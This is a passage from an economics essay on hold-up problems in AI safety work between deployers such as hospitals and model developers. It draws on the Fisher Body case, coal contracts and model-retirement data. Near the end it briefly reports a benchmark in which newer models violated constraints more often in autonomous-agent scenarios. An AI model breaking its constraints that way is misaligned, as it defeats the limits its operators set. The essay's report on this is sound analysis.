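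Grossman and Hart's result holds only if the hospital and the developer cannot contract over the safety effort itself, the later decisions about the model, or the benefits each receives. If they could contract over any one of these, they could reach the efficient outcome under any pattern of ownership. Grossman and Hart admit that it is "very strong" to assume that no part of these can go into a contract.

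The simplest solution in the worked example is a fixed price. Suppose the contract lets the hospital keep using the model for a payment of 36, however much effort the hospital has put in. The hospital then keeps the whole value of each extra unit of effort, so it chooses an effort of 12. Its net return rises from 18 to 36, while the developer receives the same 36 as before.

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that the firms' freedom to renegotiate a contract severely limits what its terms for revising the trade can achieve. But Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that a contract can restore efficient investment if the assumptions are changed slightly, so that a court can verify whether the seller delivered. The contract gives the seller the right to decide whether to deliver, and sets one payment for delivery and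 another for non-delivery.

The change matters because it lets the court assign blame when trade fails. *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005), a set of lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, explains that in Moore and Hart's version, by contrast, the court cannot tell whether the seller refused to deliver or the buyer refused to accept. A developer could then stop serving the hospital, say that the hospital had walked away, and demand a new price. With hosted models, it should be fairly easy to establish which side refused, since server logs can record who sent a request and whether it got an answer. It would be much harder to prove that a new version ranks chest pain as well as the old one.

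*Contracting on time* lists contract-law remedies for breach among the proposed cures for hold-up, including specific performance, where a court orders a party to do what it promised. Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein developed this idea in the 1990s. The more trade a contract guarantees a firm, the more reason the firm has to invest, so a guarantee that is too small leads to too little investment and one that is too large leads to too much. A well-chosen quantity can avoid both problems, even if the firms expect to renegotiate it.

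Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 12*, describe a related scheme, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that a developer's cost of serving a hospital will be either 30 or 130, and that the developer can invest to make the low cost more likely. The service will be worth either 110 or 20 to the hospital, which can invest to make the high value more likely. The two should trade only when the cost is low and the value is high, for a joint gain of 80. If the value is high half the time, a low cost is worth 40 to the pair on average, but the developer would get only 20 of this under an equal split.

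The contract therefore sets a fallback of trading 40 percent of the planned volume at a fixed price if the firms cannot agree on anything else. A low cost saves the developer 100 on the full volume and so 40 on the fallback volume, which equals what a low cost is worth to the two firms together. The hospital then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything above what the fallback would give the developer, so it has the right incentive too. The firms never use the fallback, because they always agree to trade either the full volume or nothing, but it still gives the developer the incentive to invest.

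Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, study whether option contracts work when an investor's effort also raises the asset's value to the investor, which strengthens the investor's position in later bargaining. The contracts work if this effect is stronger than the hold-up effect. Otherwise the efficient outcome is hard to reach and often impossible, unless the parties have some signal to write into the contract. If the signal is noisy, the contract may need penalties so heavy that a court would refuse to enforce them. A hospital's score on an agreed set of triage cases would be a noisy signal, because it depends on luck as well as effort.

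Guaranteed access also has a drawback that matters more for safety than for car bodies. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the model turns out to be dangerous and the developer has to withdraw it. The efficient effort is then 9 instead of 12, because the work will be worth nothing a quarter of the time. A hospital promised full compensation for its lost value would still choose 12. The contract would solve the underinvestment but encourage the hospital to do too much work tailored to a model it may have to abandon.

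### Can the firms foresee the loss and still not contract over it?

All these models raise the same basic puzzle. The hospital cuts its effort because it can work out how much it will lose in later bargaining. If it can predict the loss that well, why can't it write a contract that prevents it?

Grossman and Hart answered in a footnote that estimating what a service will be worth is easier than describing the service. If the triage model could have any of 200 faults, each with a different repair, the hospital might reasonably expect whichever repair it needs to be worth about $50,000. But to put the repairs into a contract, it would have to describe all 200.

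Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that the firms could reach the same result as a complete contract even when faults are hard to describe in advance, if they can foresee what the possible outcomes are worth to them. They would write a contract about those values and fill in the descriptions later. After a fault appears, each firm would report what the fault is and what the repair is worth, and the contract would punish them if the reports disagreed. With the right punishments, both would tell the truth.

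The weak point of a reporting scheme is the punishment, because the firms can agree to cancel it. If a disagreement obliges both firms to pay $1 million to a charity, both would rather cancel the clause than pay. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* describes Joel Watson's earlier result that reporting schemes can achieve most when the parties cannot renegotiate, less when they can renegotiate before reporting, and least when they can renegotiate afterwards. Hart and Moore also doubted such schemes in 1990, because a party can still threaten not to trade.

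Maskin and Tirole's objection is serious for anyone who wants to derive incomplete contracts from first principles, which Grossman, Hart and Moore did not do. It matters less for the triage assistant, because hold-up requires only that the actual contract leave the return on the hospital's work unsettled, even if a better contract might have settled it.

### Safety work that benefits the other firm

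In the cures above, a buyer invests to raise the value it gets from the trade, and a seller invests to lower its own costs. Hart and Moore's 1990 model similarly assumes that an investment makes the investor more productive. In 1999, Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch instead studied "cooperative" investments, which directly benefit the other party.

Suppose the developer trains the model on the hospital's own triage protocol. An effort of *y* costs the developer *y*²/2 and is worth 12*y* to the hospital, but it does not make the model cheaper to run. With no contract, the firms later split the value equally, so the developer expects 6*y* and chooses an effort of 6. Under the fixed price of 36, which corrected the hospital's underinvestment, the developer is paid the same whatever its effort, so it chooses zero.

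Letting the hospital reject poor work does not fix this. Suppose the contract sets the price at 144, which is what the efficient effort of 12 would be worth, and allows the hospital to refuse the model if it is not satisfied. The hospital would gain nothing by accepting at that price, but it would keep 72 if it refused and the firms bargained again. It therefore refuses good work as well as bad, and the developer, expecting to get half the value in any case, goes back to an effort of 6. Che and Hausch show more generally that when investments are cooperative enough and the firms cannot commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than having none.

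Later work has softened this conclusion. Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* reports a laboratory experiment with 490 participants on investments that benefited the other side. Option contracts significantly improved the incentive to invest, although standard theory predicted that contracts would be useless. One explanation is that a contract shapes what each side thinks it is entitled to, so people resist renegotiating it even when they would gain. It is unclear whether a large company's lawyers would feel the same reluctance.

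*Simple efficient contracts in complex environments* (Evans, 2008) challenged the theory itself. Its model covers Che and Hausch's case and one by Ilya Segal in which the firms do not know beforehand which of many possible goods they will want. A hospital signing up for models that the developer has not yet trained is in a similar position. In Evans's model, the firms can bargain for as long as they like. The contract gives one firm authority to set the terms and gives the other a permanent option to trade on them. An efficient outcome is then generally possible, though other outcomes may be too. It would be unusual for a developer to grant a permanent option on a model that it expects to retire.

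Safety work includes both kinds of investment:

| Work on the triage assistant | Who pays | Which firm mainly gains | Does a fixed price protect the incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and tests for the hospital's own patients | Hospital | Hospital | Mostly |
| Cheaper automated checks for misuse | Developer | Developer | Mostly |
| Training on the hospital's protocol | Developer | Hospital | No |
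| Detailed reports of the model's faults | Hospital | Developer | No |

The hospital's filters are the investment closest to the worked example, and the one that a price commitment or guaranteed access would protect most. They don't match the example exactly, because they also protect the developer's reputation. Work that one firm does for the other, such as fault reports and training for one customer, is harder to protect, and it also relies on knowledge that only one of them has.

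For that kind of work, paying for the effort may be more promising than fixing the price of access. The hospital could buy a stated number of days from the developer's engineers, and the developer could pay for each fault it confirms. But the number of days is easy to count and a poor measure of the work's quality, and a payment for each fault could bring in many reports of trivial faults and few of dangerous ones.

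## How well does hold-up explain investment in other industries?

The best-known example of hold-up comes from the American car industry of the 1920s. General Motors bought car bodies from Fisher Body and took full ownership of the company in 1926. Klein, Crawford and Alchian used the case in 1978 to illustrate their theory, and many textbooks repeated the example. Economists who later went through the letters, minutes and court testimony disagree about whether a hold-up took place.

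### General Motors and Fisher Body

*The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) describes the terms on which GM agreed in 1919 to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. The commitment protected Fisher, which had to build plants that would be worth less to any other customer. To protect GM from overcharging, the two firms fixed the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, and Fisher promised not to charge GM more than others for similar bodies. GM also bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares, but they went into a trust that could act only unanimously, which left the Fisher brothers in control for five years.

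In the standard account, demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected, and Fisher exploited the price formula. It hired workers instead of buying machines and put its plants far from GM's, because it could add 17.6 percent to what it spent on wages and freight. GM could not get the car bodies from another supplier, so it acquired Fisher.

Coase listed eight body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925, all near a GM plant. The standard account relied on testimony from GM's president, Alfred Sloan, which Coase read as being about who should pay for the plants, not where they should go. GM paid for at least one of them, which Coase thought was normal because customers often paid for equipment that served only them. He also found it "ludicrous" to suppose that the Fisher brothers, who by then held senior posts at GM, would have deliberately run up its costs.

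*Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) argues that GM mainly wanted the Fisher brothers' skills. GM completed its purchase of Fisher Body in 1926 because it feared the brothers would leave and because new body plants were hard to finance. Freeland thinks the brothers did hold GM up, but only after they became its employees. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) describes the relationship between GM and Fisher Body before the merger as one of trust.

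In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) accepted that Fisher had generally built plants close to GM until 1924. He dated the hold-up to 1925, when demand surged and Fisher refused to build a plant in Flint, Michigan. Coase's more innocent explanation for the refusal was that Fisher could supply its other customers more cheaply from Detroit.

Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, then described a different hold-up, in which Fisher got GM to pay for half of the new plants while the price formula stayed the same. As an invented example, suppose that bodies with a variable cost of $10 million a year require a $10 million plant. The markup brings in $1.76 million a year, or 17.6 percent of Fisher's investment. If GM pays for half the plant, the same markup is 35.2 percent of Fisher's investment. In 2000, however, Klein had mentioned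 GM's financing of at least three plants while describing the years when the contract worked well. Whether the payments were a hold-up depends on whether GM would have made them had it been free to buy bodies elsewhere, and the two sides still interpret the records differently.

Even if Klein is right, the case is weak evidence that hold-up reduces investment. Klein agrees that all the new plants of 1922–24 were built beside GM's, and he describes the result as a transfer of wealth. The main loss he identifies came in 1925 and 1926, when the firms were deadlocked and Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit instead of from a more efficient site in Flint. That looks more like the costly haggling in Williamson's theory than the initial underinvestment in the property-rights theory. The most specialised equipment, the tools and dies for GM's bodies, was never at risk because GM owned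 it.

The Fisher Body example attracted little interest for ten years, until Coase questioned the importance of hold-up at a conference in 1987, according to his later account in *The holdup game* (2020). Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) attributes the example's survival to economists liking a good illustration more than comprehensive statistics.

### Coal contracts and car components

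Coase thought that firms could usually manage the risk of specific investments by contract. His example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames. GM was its main customer and much of its equipment was useful only for GM's cars, yet the two firms worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. If Coase is right, firms should sign longer contracts when more specific investment is at stake, but Klein would expect this too.

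Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this on 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. One sign of specific investment was a power station built at the mouth of a mine, since it has few convenient alternatives to that mine. Another was a coal region with little spot trading (one-off purchases at the current price). Where specific investment mattered more, the parties committed themselves for longer and relied less on repeated bargaining. Coal contracts were long by the standards of most industries, and *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* puts their average length at around 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s.

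Later work mostly supports Joskow. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) studied contracts in the Powder River Basin, a large American coal region. Contracts were longer where mines had invested in reserves and utilities had built generating units for a particular coal. But contrary to the theory, they were shorter where a mine had dedicated more capacity to the buyer. They were also shorter between firms that had traded with each other before, perhaps because experience had reduced the need for a formal promise.

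These correlations do not show which way the causation runs. A utility may sign a long contract because it has built a station for one mine's coal, or it may build such a station because it already has a long contract. *Pricing Arrangements in US Coal Supply Contracts* identifies this as the main obstacle to measuring the effect. *Regulation and Contract Design* avoids the problem by using the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, a change that the firms did not choose. It compares how contracts changed at plants that the amendment affected differently, and finds that a fall in specific investment led to shorter contracts and more fixed prices.

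Some long contracts may have little to do with hold-up. *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* summarises Akshaya Jha's research on the coal purchases of almost every American power plant from 1983 to 1997. Plants that faced more uncertain spot prices signed longer contracts, as a cautious buyer would even if it fully trusted its supplier.

The car industry offers a test based on knowledge instead of location. Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied which components GM and Ford made themselves. They expected the firms to make a component in-house if a supplier that helped develop it would gain know-how that a replacement would have to learn again. They measured this know-how by the engineering effort needed to design each component, and found that components requiring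 more effort were more likely to be made in-house. They concluded, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), that the two firms were avoiding an "exploitable first-mover advantage".

AI safety work is more like the component engineering that Monteverde and Teece studied than like a coal mine. An engineer who has spent a year learning how a model fails on triage cases has the kind of knowledge they had in mind. But difficult components also need more engineering, so their measure may partly reflect complexity.

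### Ownership is easier to count than investment

In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) surveyed this literature and called the evidence for Williamson's predictions "overwhelming". Their tables give the following counts, with some studies counted more than once.

| Source of specificity | Results | Significantly more integration | Significantly less integration |
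|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Skills and knowledge | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Capacity dedicated to one partner | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| General measures | 3 | 3 | 0 |

That is a good record, but most of the studies compare firms at a single point in time, and many rely on managers' own ratings of how specialised an input is. Few test whether specificity matters more when contracts are less complete, although the theory depends on the two occurring together. None of the results in the table is about software.

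A larger problem for the AI question is that these studies explain who owns what, not how much anyone invests. Lafontaine and Slade found very few direct tests of the property-rights theory, the one that predicts underinvestment. Its predictions are sometimes the opposite of Williamson's. If a supplier's own investment becomes more productive, Williamson's theory predicts a merger, because more value is at stake in the relationship. The property-rights theory predicts that the supplier will stay independent, because ownership gives it a reason to invest. Where the theories disagree, studies of manufacturers and their suppliers mostly support Williamson's, while studies of franchises and retailers give more support to the property-rights theory.

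Of the 16 studies in the survey's table on what happens after firms integrate, only two measure investment. One found that hospitals invested more in health care services when they integrated with physicians. The other found that integrated chemical producers adjusted their investment less to changing conditions. Neither result shows how much investment separate firms give up because they fear hold-up. Integration can also change investment by giving a firm more money, better information or different managers.

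There is better evidence that firms exploit dependence when they can. Power stations at the mouth of a mine have a strong position as buyers. Joe Kerkvliet found that stations under common ownership with their mine exploited this position significantly less than independent stations did. Erin Anderson asked sales managers whether their salespeople distorted information to protect themselves, and found more opportunism where specificity was higher.

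One study in the survey looked at hygiene, which is close to safety, and found that restaurants owned by a chain scored better than franchised ones. The reason may be free-riding rather than hold-up, because a franchisee pays the full cost of a clean kitchen but shares the benefit to the brand with every other restaurant in the chain. A hospital that relies on a developer's reputation might underinvest in safety for the same reason.

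Nineteenth-century waterworks show how a contract can hold back improvements without anyone making a threat. Masten (2021), in *Adaptation, adjudication, and private ordering*, describes private American water companies that earned fixed fees regardless of how much water they supplied. A new main or a repair therefore brought in little extra money, and every improvement meant another negotiation with the city. Masten argues that this helped persuade cities to take over the waterworks. A developer that charges per request is in a similar position if a hospital asks for a safety fix that will not increase the hospital's use of the model.

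### Why people invest more than the bare theory predicts

Laboratory experiments can measure investment directly, because the experimenter sets its cost and return. In a simple hold-up experiment, one player pays to create a sum of money, and the other then proposes how to divide it. If both care only about money, the second player would offer almost nothing, so the first never invests.

Real players are less predictable. An investor may reject an insulting offer even though both players then get nothing, and many proposers offer a reasonable share because they fear rejection or think that share is fair. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson let players communicate and found that promises from the other player and threats from the investor both reduced the hold-up problem, though the promises were more credible. Hoppe and Schmitz's result on option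 contracts, described earlier, is consistent with these findings.

Companies have their own reasons not to exploit their partners, even if they are less sentimental than laboratory volunteers. Coase emphasised that a firm which exploits one partner risks losing future business. Klein partly agrees. In his account, reputation and contract terms together create a "self-enforcing range", within which neither firm gains by exploiting the other. A hold-up happens when an unexpected change, such as the surge in demand for closed cars, makes the gain from exploitation outweigh the damage to the firm's reputation.

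The size of the effect depends heavily on how often hold-up occurs. In the earlier worked example, a hospital with fully specific work and an equal split cut its effort from 12 units to 6, which reduced the joint surplus by 25 percent. If instead a fixed price holds nine times out of ten, and the firms bargain over the gain only in the tenth case, the hospital expects to keep 95 percent of the value of each unit of effort. It chooses 11.4 units, and the loss is only 0.25 percent. Hold-ups could therefore be very costly to the firms that suffer them and still have little effect on investment overall.

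### What a study of AI safety work would have to measure

If a study found that hospitals with specialised safety needs used in-house models more often, it would repeat the car-component result but would not show that anyone had done less safety work. To show that, a study would need to measure the work itself, such as the number of local cases tested, the share of answers that staff review, and the hours spent on filters. It would also need to separate work fitted to one model from work that can be moved to another, since total spending can hide a shift between the two.

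The researchers would then need to know what each hospital would lose by leaving its developer and how much of that loss its contract already protects against. They would also need a change in this exposure that the hospitals did not choose, like the Clean Air Act amendment. Suppose one developer unexpectedly guaranteed its prices for three years and a similar developer did not. If hold-up had been discouraging safety work, fitted work should rise among the first developer's customers, and rise most among those that would find it hardest to leave. The guarantee would have to cover only the price, because a promise to keep the same model running would make fitted work last longer, which would encourage hospitals to do more of it even if they had never feared a hold-up.

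## Which AI safety investments are tied to one developer?

Hold-up threatens specific assets, which are worth much less outside one trading relationship. Movable assets such as software can be specific, and many fixed assets are not. If fifty firms would rent a warehouse beside a motorway at about the same price, no tenant can hold up its owner, even though the warehouse can't move. An engineer can work anywhere, but her knowledge of one customer's machines may be worthless to everyone else.

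Developers can't recover the cost of training a model, but the weights are rarely specific to one deployer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the computing for training cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The same weights can serve thousands of customers at once, so if the hospital group with the triage assistant leaves, they are worth almost as much as before. The group therefore can't use the cost of training as bargaining leverage, and the fear of losing one customer gives the developer little reason to skimp on safety training that serves them all. The risk of hold-up lies in the smaller things that the two firms make for each other.

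### Williamson's six kinds of specificity

Williamson named four kinds of asset specificity in the 1980s (site, physical, human and dedicated assets) and later added brand-name capital and temporal specificity. All six have some counterpart in AI safety work.

Site specificity arises when firms build next to each other, as when a power station is built at the mouth of a coal mine. The nearest equivalent in AI is a rule about where data must stay. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six world regions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the five finalists, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, was available in all the regions Verint needed outside the United States. A hospital that must keep its records in one country may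 have just as few alternative models to choose from.

Physical specificity usually means equipment tailored to one partner, such as the dies for a particular car body. Prompts, filter thresholds and fine-tuned models are also tailored to one partner, although they have no physical form. Human specificity is knowledge useful with only one partner, such as a nurse's sense of which symptoms a particular model tends to underrate.

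Dedicated assets are general-purpose capacity that a supplier would not have built without one large customer. A developer might rent extra chips to serve a hospital chain and have too many if the chain left. This risk currently looks small, because the chips can serve other customers and are in short supply. Taboga notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its capacity.

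Brand-name capital is reputation that two firms share. For example, if a hospital advertises its assistant under a developer's name and then switches developers, it would have to explain the change to its patients.

Temporal specificity means that delay causes large losses. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched changes in open-source software to the official retirements of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the fixes that programmers made after a model had shut down, only 27% came within a month. Some of these applications were probably not in active use, but a hospital could not leave patients waiting for a month. A deployer that can't pause its service is in a weaker bargaining position than its switching cost alone suggests. The staffed telephone line that protects the hospital's patients during an outage also gives the hospital time to negotiate.

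### What carries over to another model

A piece of safety work may be tied to one version of a model, one developer, one use, or none of these. The main items for the triage assistant sort roughly as follows.

| Safety investment | Mainly tied to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training built into the weights | None | It serves every customer |
| Skill in testing and replacing models | None | Staff can apply it to any model |
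| Past cases with known outcomes | Use | Any triage model can take the same test |
| Review procedures, escalation rules and telephone line | Use | They depend on the patients and staff |
| Audit logs | Use, or developer if the group can't export them | The record is valuable wherever the group can read it |
| Prompts | Version, in part | Medical rules carry over, but workarounds for a model's quirks do not |
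| Filter thresholds | Version | Scores shift when the model changes |
| Knowledge of the model's failures | Version, and partly developer | A successor may share some weaknesses |
| Safety fine-tune hosted by the developer | Version and developer | The group can't take it away, and a new base model needs a new one |
| Fault-reporting channel and contacts | Developer | They outlast a version but not a change of supplier |
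| Completed safety approval | Version and use | It covers one model in one setting |

Safety work that is specific to a use but not to a developer gives the developer no leverage. The hospital group can take its library of past triage cases to any rival developer, even though the library would be useless to a bank.

A safety filter's threshold can be tied to one version of a model even when the prompts used to set it are reusable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals and flags a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the threshold. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When they reset the threshold using stored harmless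 prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to its target. An API customer usually can't read a model's internal signals, but any filter with a cut-off score could fail in the same way. If a hospital's filter suddenly flags 15% of ordinary questions, nurses may stop taking the flags seriously.

Some writers doubt that tests carry over from one model to another. Taboga lists evaluation suites tuned to one model's behaviour among switching costs, and Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects firms to become dependent partly because they tailor their evaluation procedures to one model or platform. Tests written around a model's known quirk, such as missing negations, don't carry over, but a patient record with a known outcome can still be used to test a different model.

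*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running every update on the same set of test requests and measuring how often the outcome changes. If the hospital group kept 2,000 cases and the new version sent 60 of them to a different queue, the rate would be 3%, and nurses could review those 60 first. The measure would miss a patient who was still told to see a doctor tomorrow but now got bad advice about medication, so the group would also need to check what the answers say.

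Prompts may carry over between models better than one would expect. Casey and colleagues tried the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku on other models, then tried to improve it by hand and with automatic tools. No new version was clearly better. Two models failed because they could not keep to the required output format, and Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the team added examples to the prompt. But Verint mainly tested whether answers were correct and well phrased. Safety instructions may carry over less well, because they often exist to correct one model's particular failures.

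Fine-tuned applications are the hardest to move. Kim found that when programmers replaced the base model, they added a median of 6 lines of code to applications that used only prompts and 693 to those that used fine-tuning, because the new base model made the tuned version useless. Only 62 applications were in the fine-tuned group, so the exact figure is not very reliable, though the gap is large. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of AI supply, also identifies fine-tuning pipelines as a source of customer dependence that remains even if many developers compete.

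How hard it is to switch models also depends on practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the software company Tursio, which took a couple of months to switch models the first time. Once it had a set of migration tests and a routine for correcting failed prompts, switching took a couple of weeks. Such a routine is a general investment, and it makes the company's other investments less specific to one developer.

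### Accountability assets and open protocols

*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies Williamson's theory to firms that sell AI products for a single field, such as accounting or healthcare. General-purpose agents increasingly call these products as tools, so the firms depend on whoever runs the agent, much as a deployer depends on a developer. Hydari and Muzaffar advise these firms to invest mostly in "accountability assets", including evidence trails, review processes, escalation paths and professional sign-off, because these stay valuable with any agent. They are warier of fitting a product to one agent's tool format, identity system or ranking rules.

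This supports the sorting in the table. It also suggests that much safety work is not exposed to hold-up, because accountability assets overlap heavily with what a careful hospital would build anyway. For example, a nurse's sign-off on an urgent case means the same thing whichever model drafted the summary.

However, firms can accidentally turn a portable asset into one tied to a single developer. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up as an organisation moves its decision rules into prompts and agent instructions, where they are hard to find, test and update. Suppose the hospital's rule for chest pain exists only in a long prompt, mixed with workarounds for one model. Anyone who changes the model then has to work out which sentences are medical policy and which are workarounds. Keeping the policy in a separate document takes little work and makes it easier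 to switch developers.

Hydari and Muzaffar also argue that most of these firms connect through open protocols or standard terms, without negotiating a contract. They think Williamson's theory fits negotiated partnerships better, and that firms on open protocols face a different danger, which is that the agent's owner may build a competing feature or have its agent call other tools first. They base their claim about what most firms do on examples rather than a count.

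A firm that connects through a public standard, without a negotiated contract, has probably sunk less money into one partner, so it has less to lose from hold-up. But it also has fewer promises to rely on if the partner changes the terms. A small clinic that accepts a developer's standard API terms and then spends heavily on filters fitted to that developer is more exposed than a hospital chain with the same filters and a negotiated price.

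### When a new version destroys the value

When a developer replaces a model, a hospital's old prompts and thresholds may stop working. This is obsolescence, because the hospital's safety work loses value and nobody gains what the hospital lost. In a hold-up, the work keeps its value, but the hospital's partner takes part of that value through the terms of the deal.

Suppose that $360,000 of the hospital group's $600,000 of fitted work is tied to the model version and $240,000 to the developer. While the version is running, moving to a rival would cost $600,000. Once the developer retires it, the group must spend $360,000 to stay or $600,000 to leave, a difference of $240,000. That difference is now the most the developer can extract, down from $600,000, so this is the cheapest time for the group to switch.

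Obsolescence could reduce fitted work more than hold-up does. In the earlier worked example, where each unit of effort was worth 12, hold-up with an equal split cut effort from 12 units to 6 at worst. Suppose that value of 12 is spread evenly over three years. If a new version makes the work useless after one year, each unit is worth 4, and even a single owner of both firms would stop at 4 units. Casey and colleagues say forced replacements come roughly every 12 months, so one year is a realistic life for the work most closely fitted to a version.

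Part of this reduction is sensible, because a filter designed to last three years is not worth building for a model that will be available for one. The reduction may still be bad for patients, but a promise not to raise prices would not prevent it. The hospital would need longer availability, adequate notice of a retirement, or tests and filters that still work after the change. The two problems can also overlap, as when a developer retires a version mainly to push dependent customers onto a more expensive one.

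Upgrades change behaviour even when the new model is better on average. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated each question 50 times. Some upgrades raised the overall score but made the answers reliably worse on as many as 8.3% of the questions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models as automatic graders of search results. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than its predecessor but misgraded 5.7% of the items the older model had graded correctly. A hospital that uses one model to check another's answers could have the same problem when it upgrades the checking model.

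Newer models are not reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model behaved worse in four of the nine families. The rate of bad behaviour rose by 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family, increases too large to be explained by chance. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests by default than their predecessors. Fewer refusals could improve a triage assistant, unless the hospital had been relying on them to send difficult cases to a nurse.

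Switching developers probably changes a model's behaviour more than upgrading does. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that when models refuse and when they comply varies less within a model family than between families, even over several generations. Its evidence on generations comes from open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen, so the finding may not hold for the closed models that most hospitals would use. If it does, the hospital has a reason to stay with its developer, but it still has to test each upgrade.

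### How often deployers switch

IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in early 2026, and 71% said changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. The question covers everything from data storage to staff habits, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from safety work.

Few firms switch providers, but many add a second or third. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. It also describes how JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees so it could move between outside models, and how Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from four developers.

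a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a venture capital firm, points the same way. It cites data on about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so roughly 40% or more must have used both. But a company with two suppliers may not be able to replace either of them in a given product. A hospital group could use one developer's model for billing letters and another's for triage and still have nothing ready to take over the triage.

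Kim's data come closer to a test, because they cover model retirements, when leaving a developer is relatively easy. Of the migrations that named a destination, only 8% moved to a different developer, and another 16% added a second developer alongside the first. Programmers were no more likely to leave if the retirement had broken their application. Safety work tied to one developer is unlikely to explain why most stayed, since only 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Most of these programmers simply replaced one model name with another. They may have been satisfied with the developer, or not thought it worth comparing alternatives. Large companies with formal risk controls could behave differently.

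Safety concerns can also lead deployers to switch models. In a 2024 survey by the investor Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than the 44% that mentioned price. Developers that neglect safety may therefore lose customers, at least those that have not tailored their own work too closely to the model.

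Gateways and the Model Context Protocol make it easier for a deployer to switch developers. A gateway is software that sends requests to whichever model the deployer chooses, and the protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the protocol lowers switching costs but that hosted memory and document stores raise them again, because a customer must export the data that has built up there.

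Gateways redirect requests to a new model but don't check whether it ranks chest pain correctly. In Kim's sample, only 3% of migrations were in code that already had a gateway, and those programmers did not act any earlier than the rest.

### Open-weight substitutes and falling prices

Some companies have moved a large share of their work to open-weight models. The startup Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Tinder began sending some users' requests to open-weight models after its projected annual bill rose from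 $1 million to $10 million in six months.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. Their volume nearly tripled over those six months, but total traffic grew much faster. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

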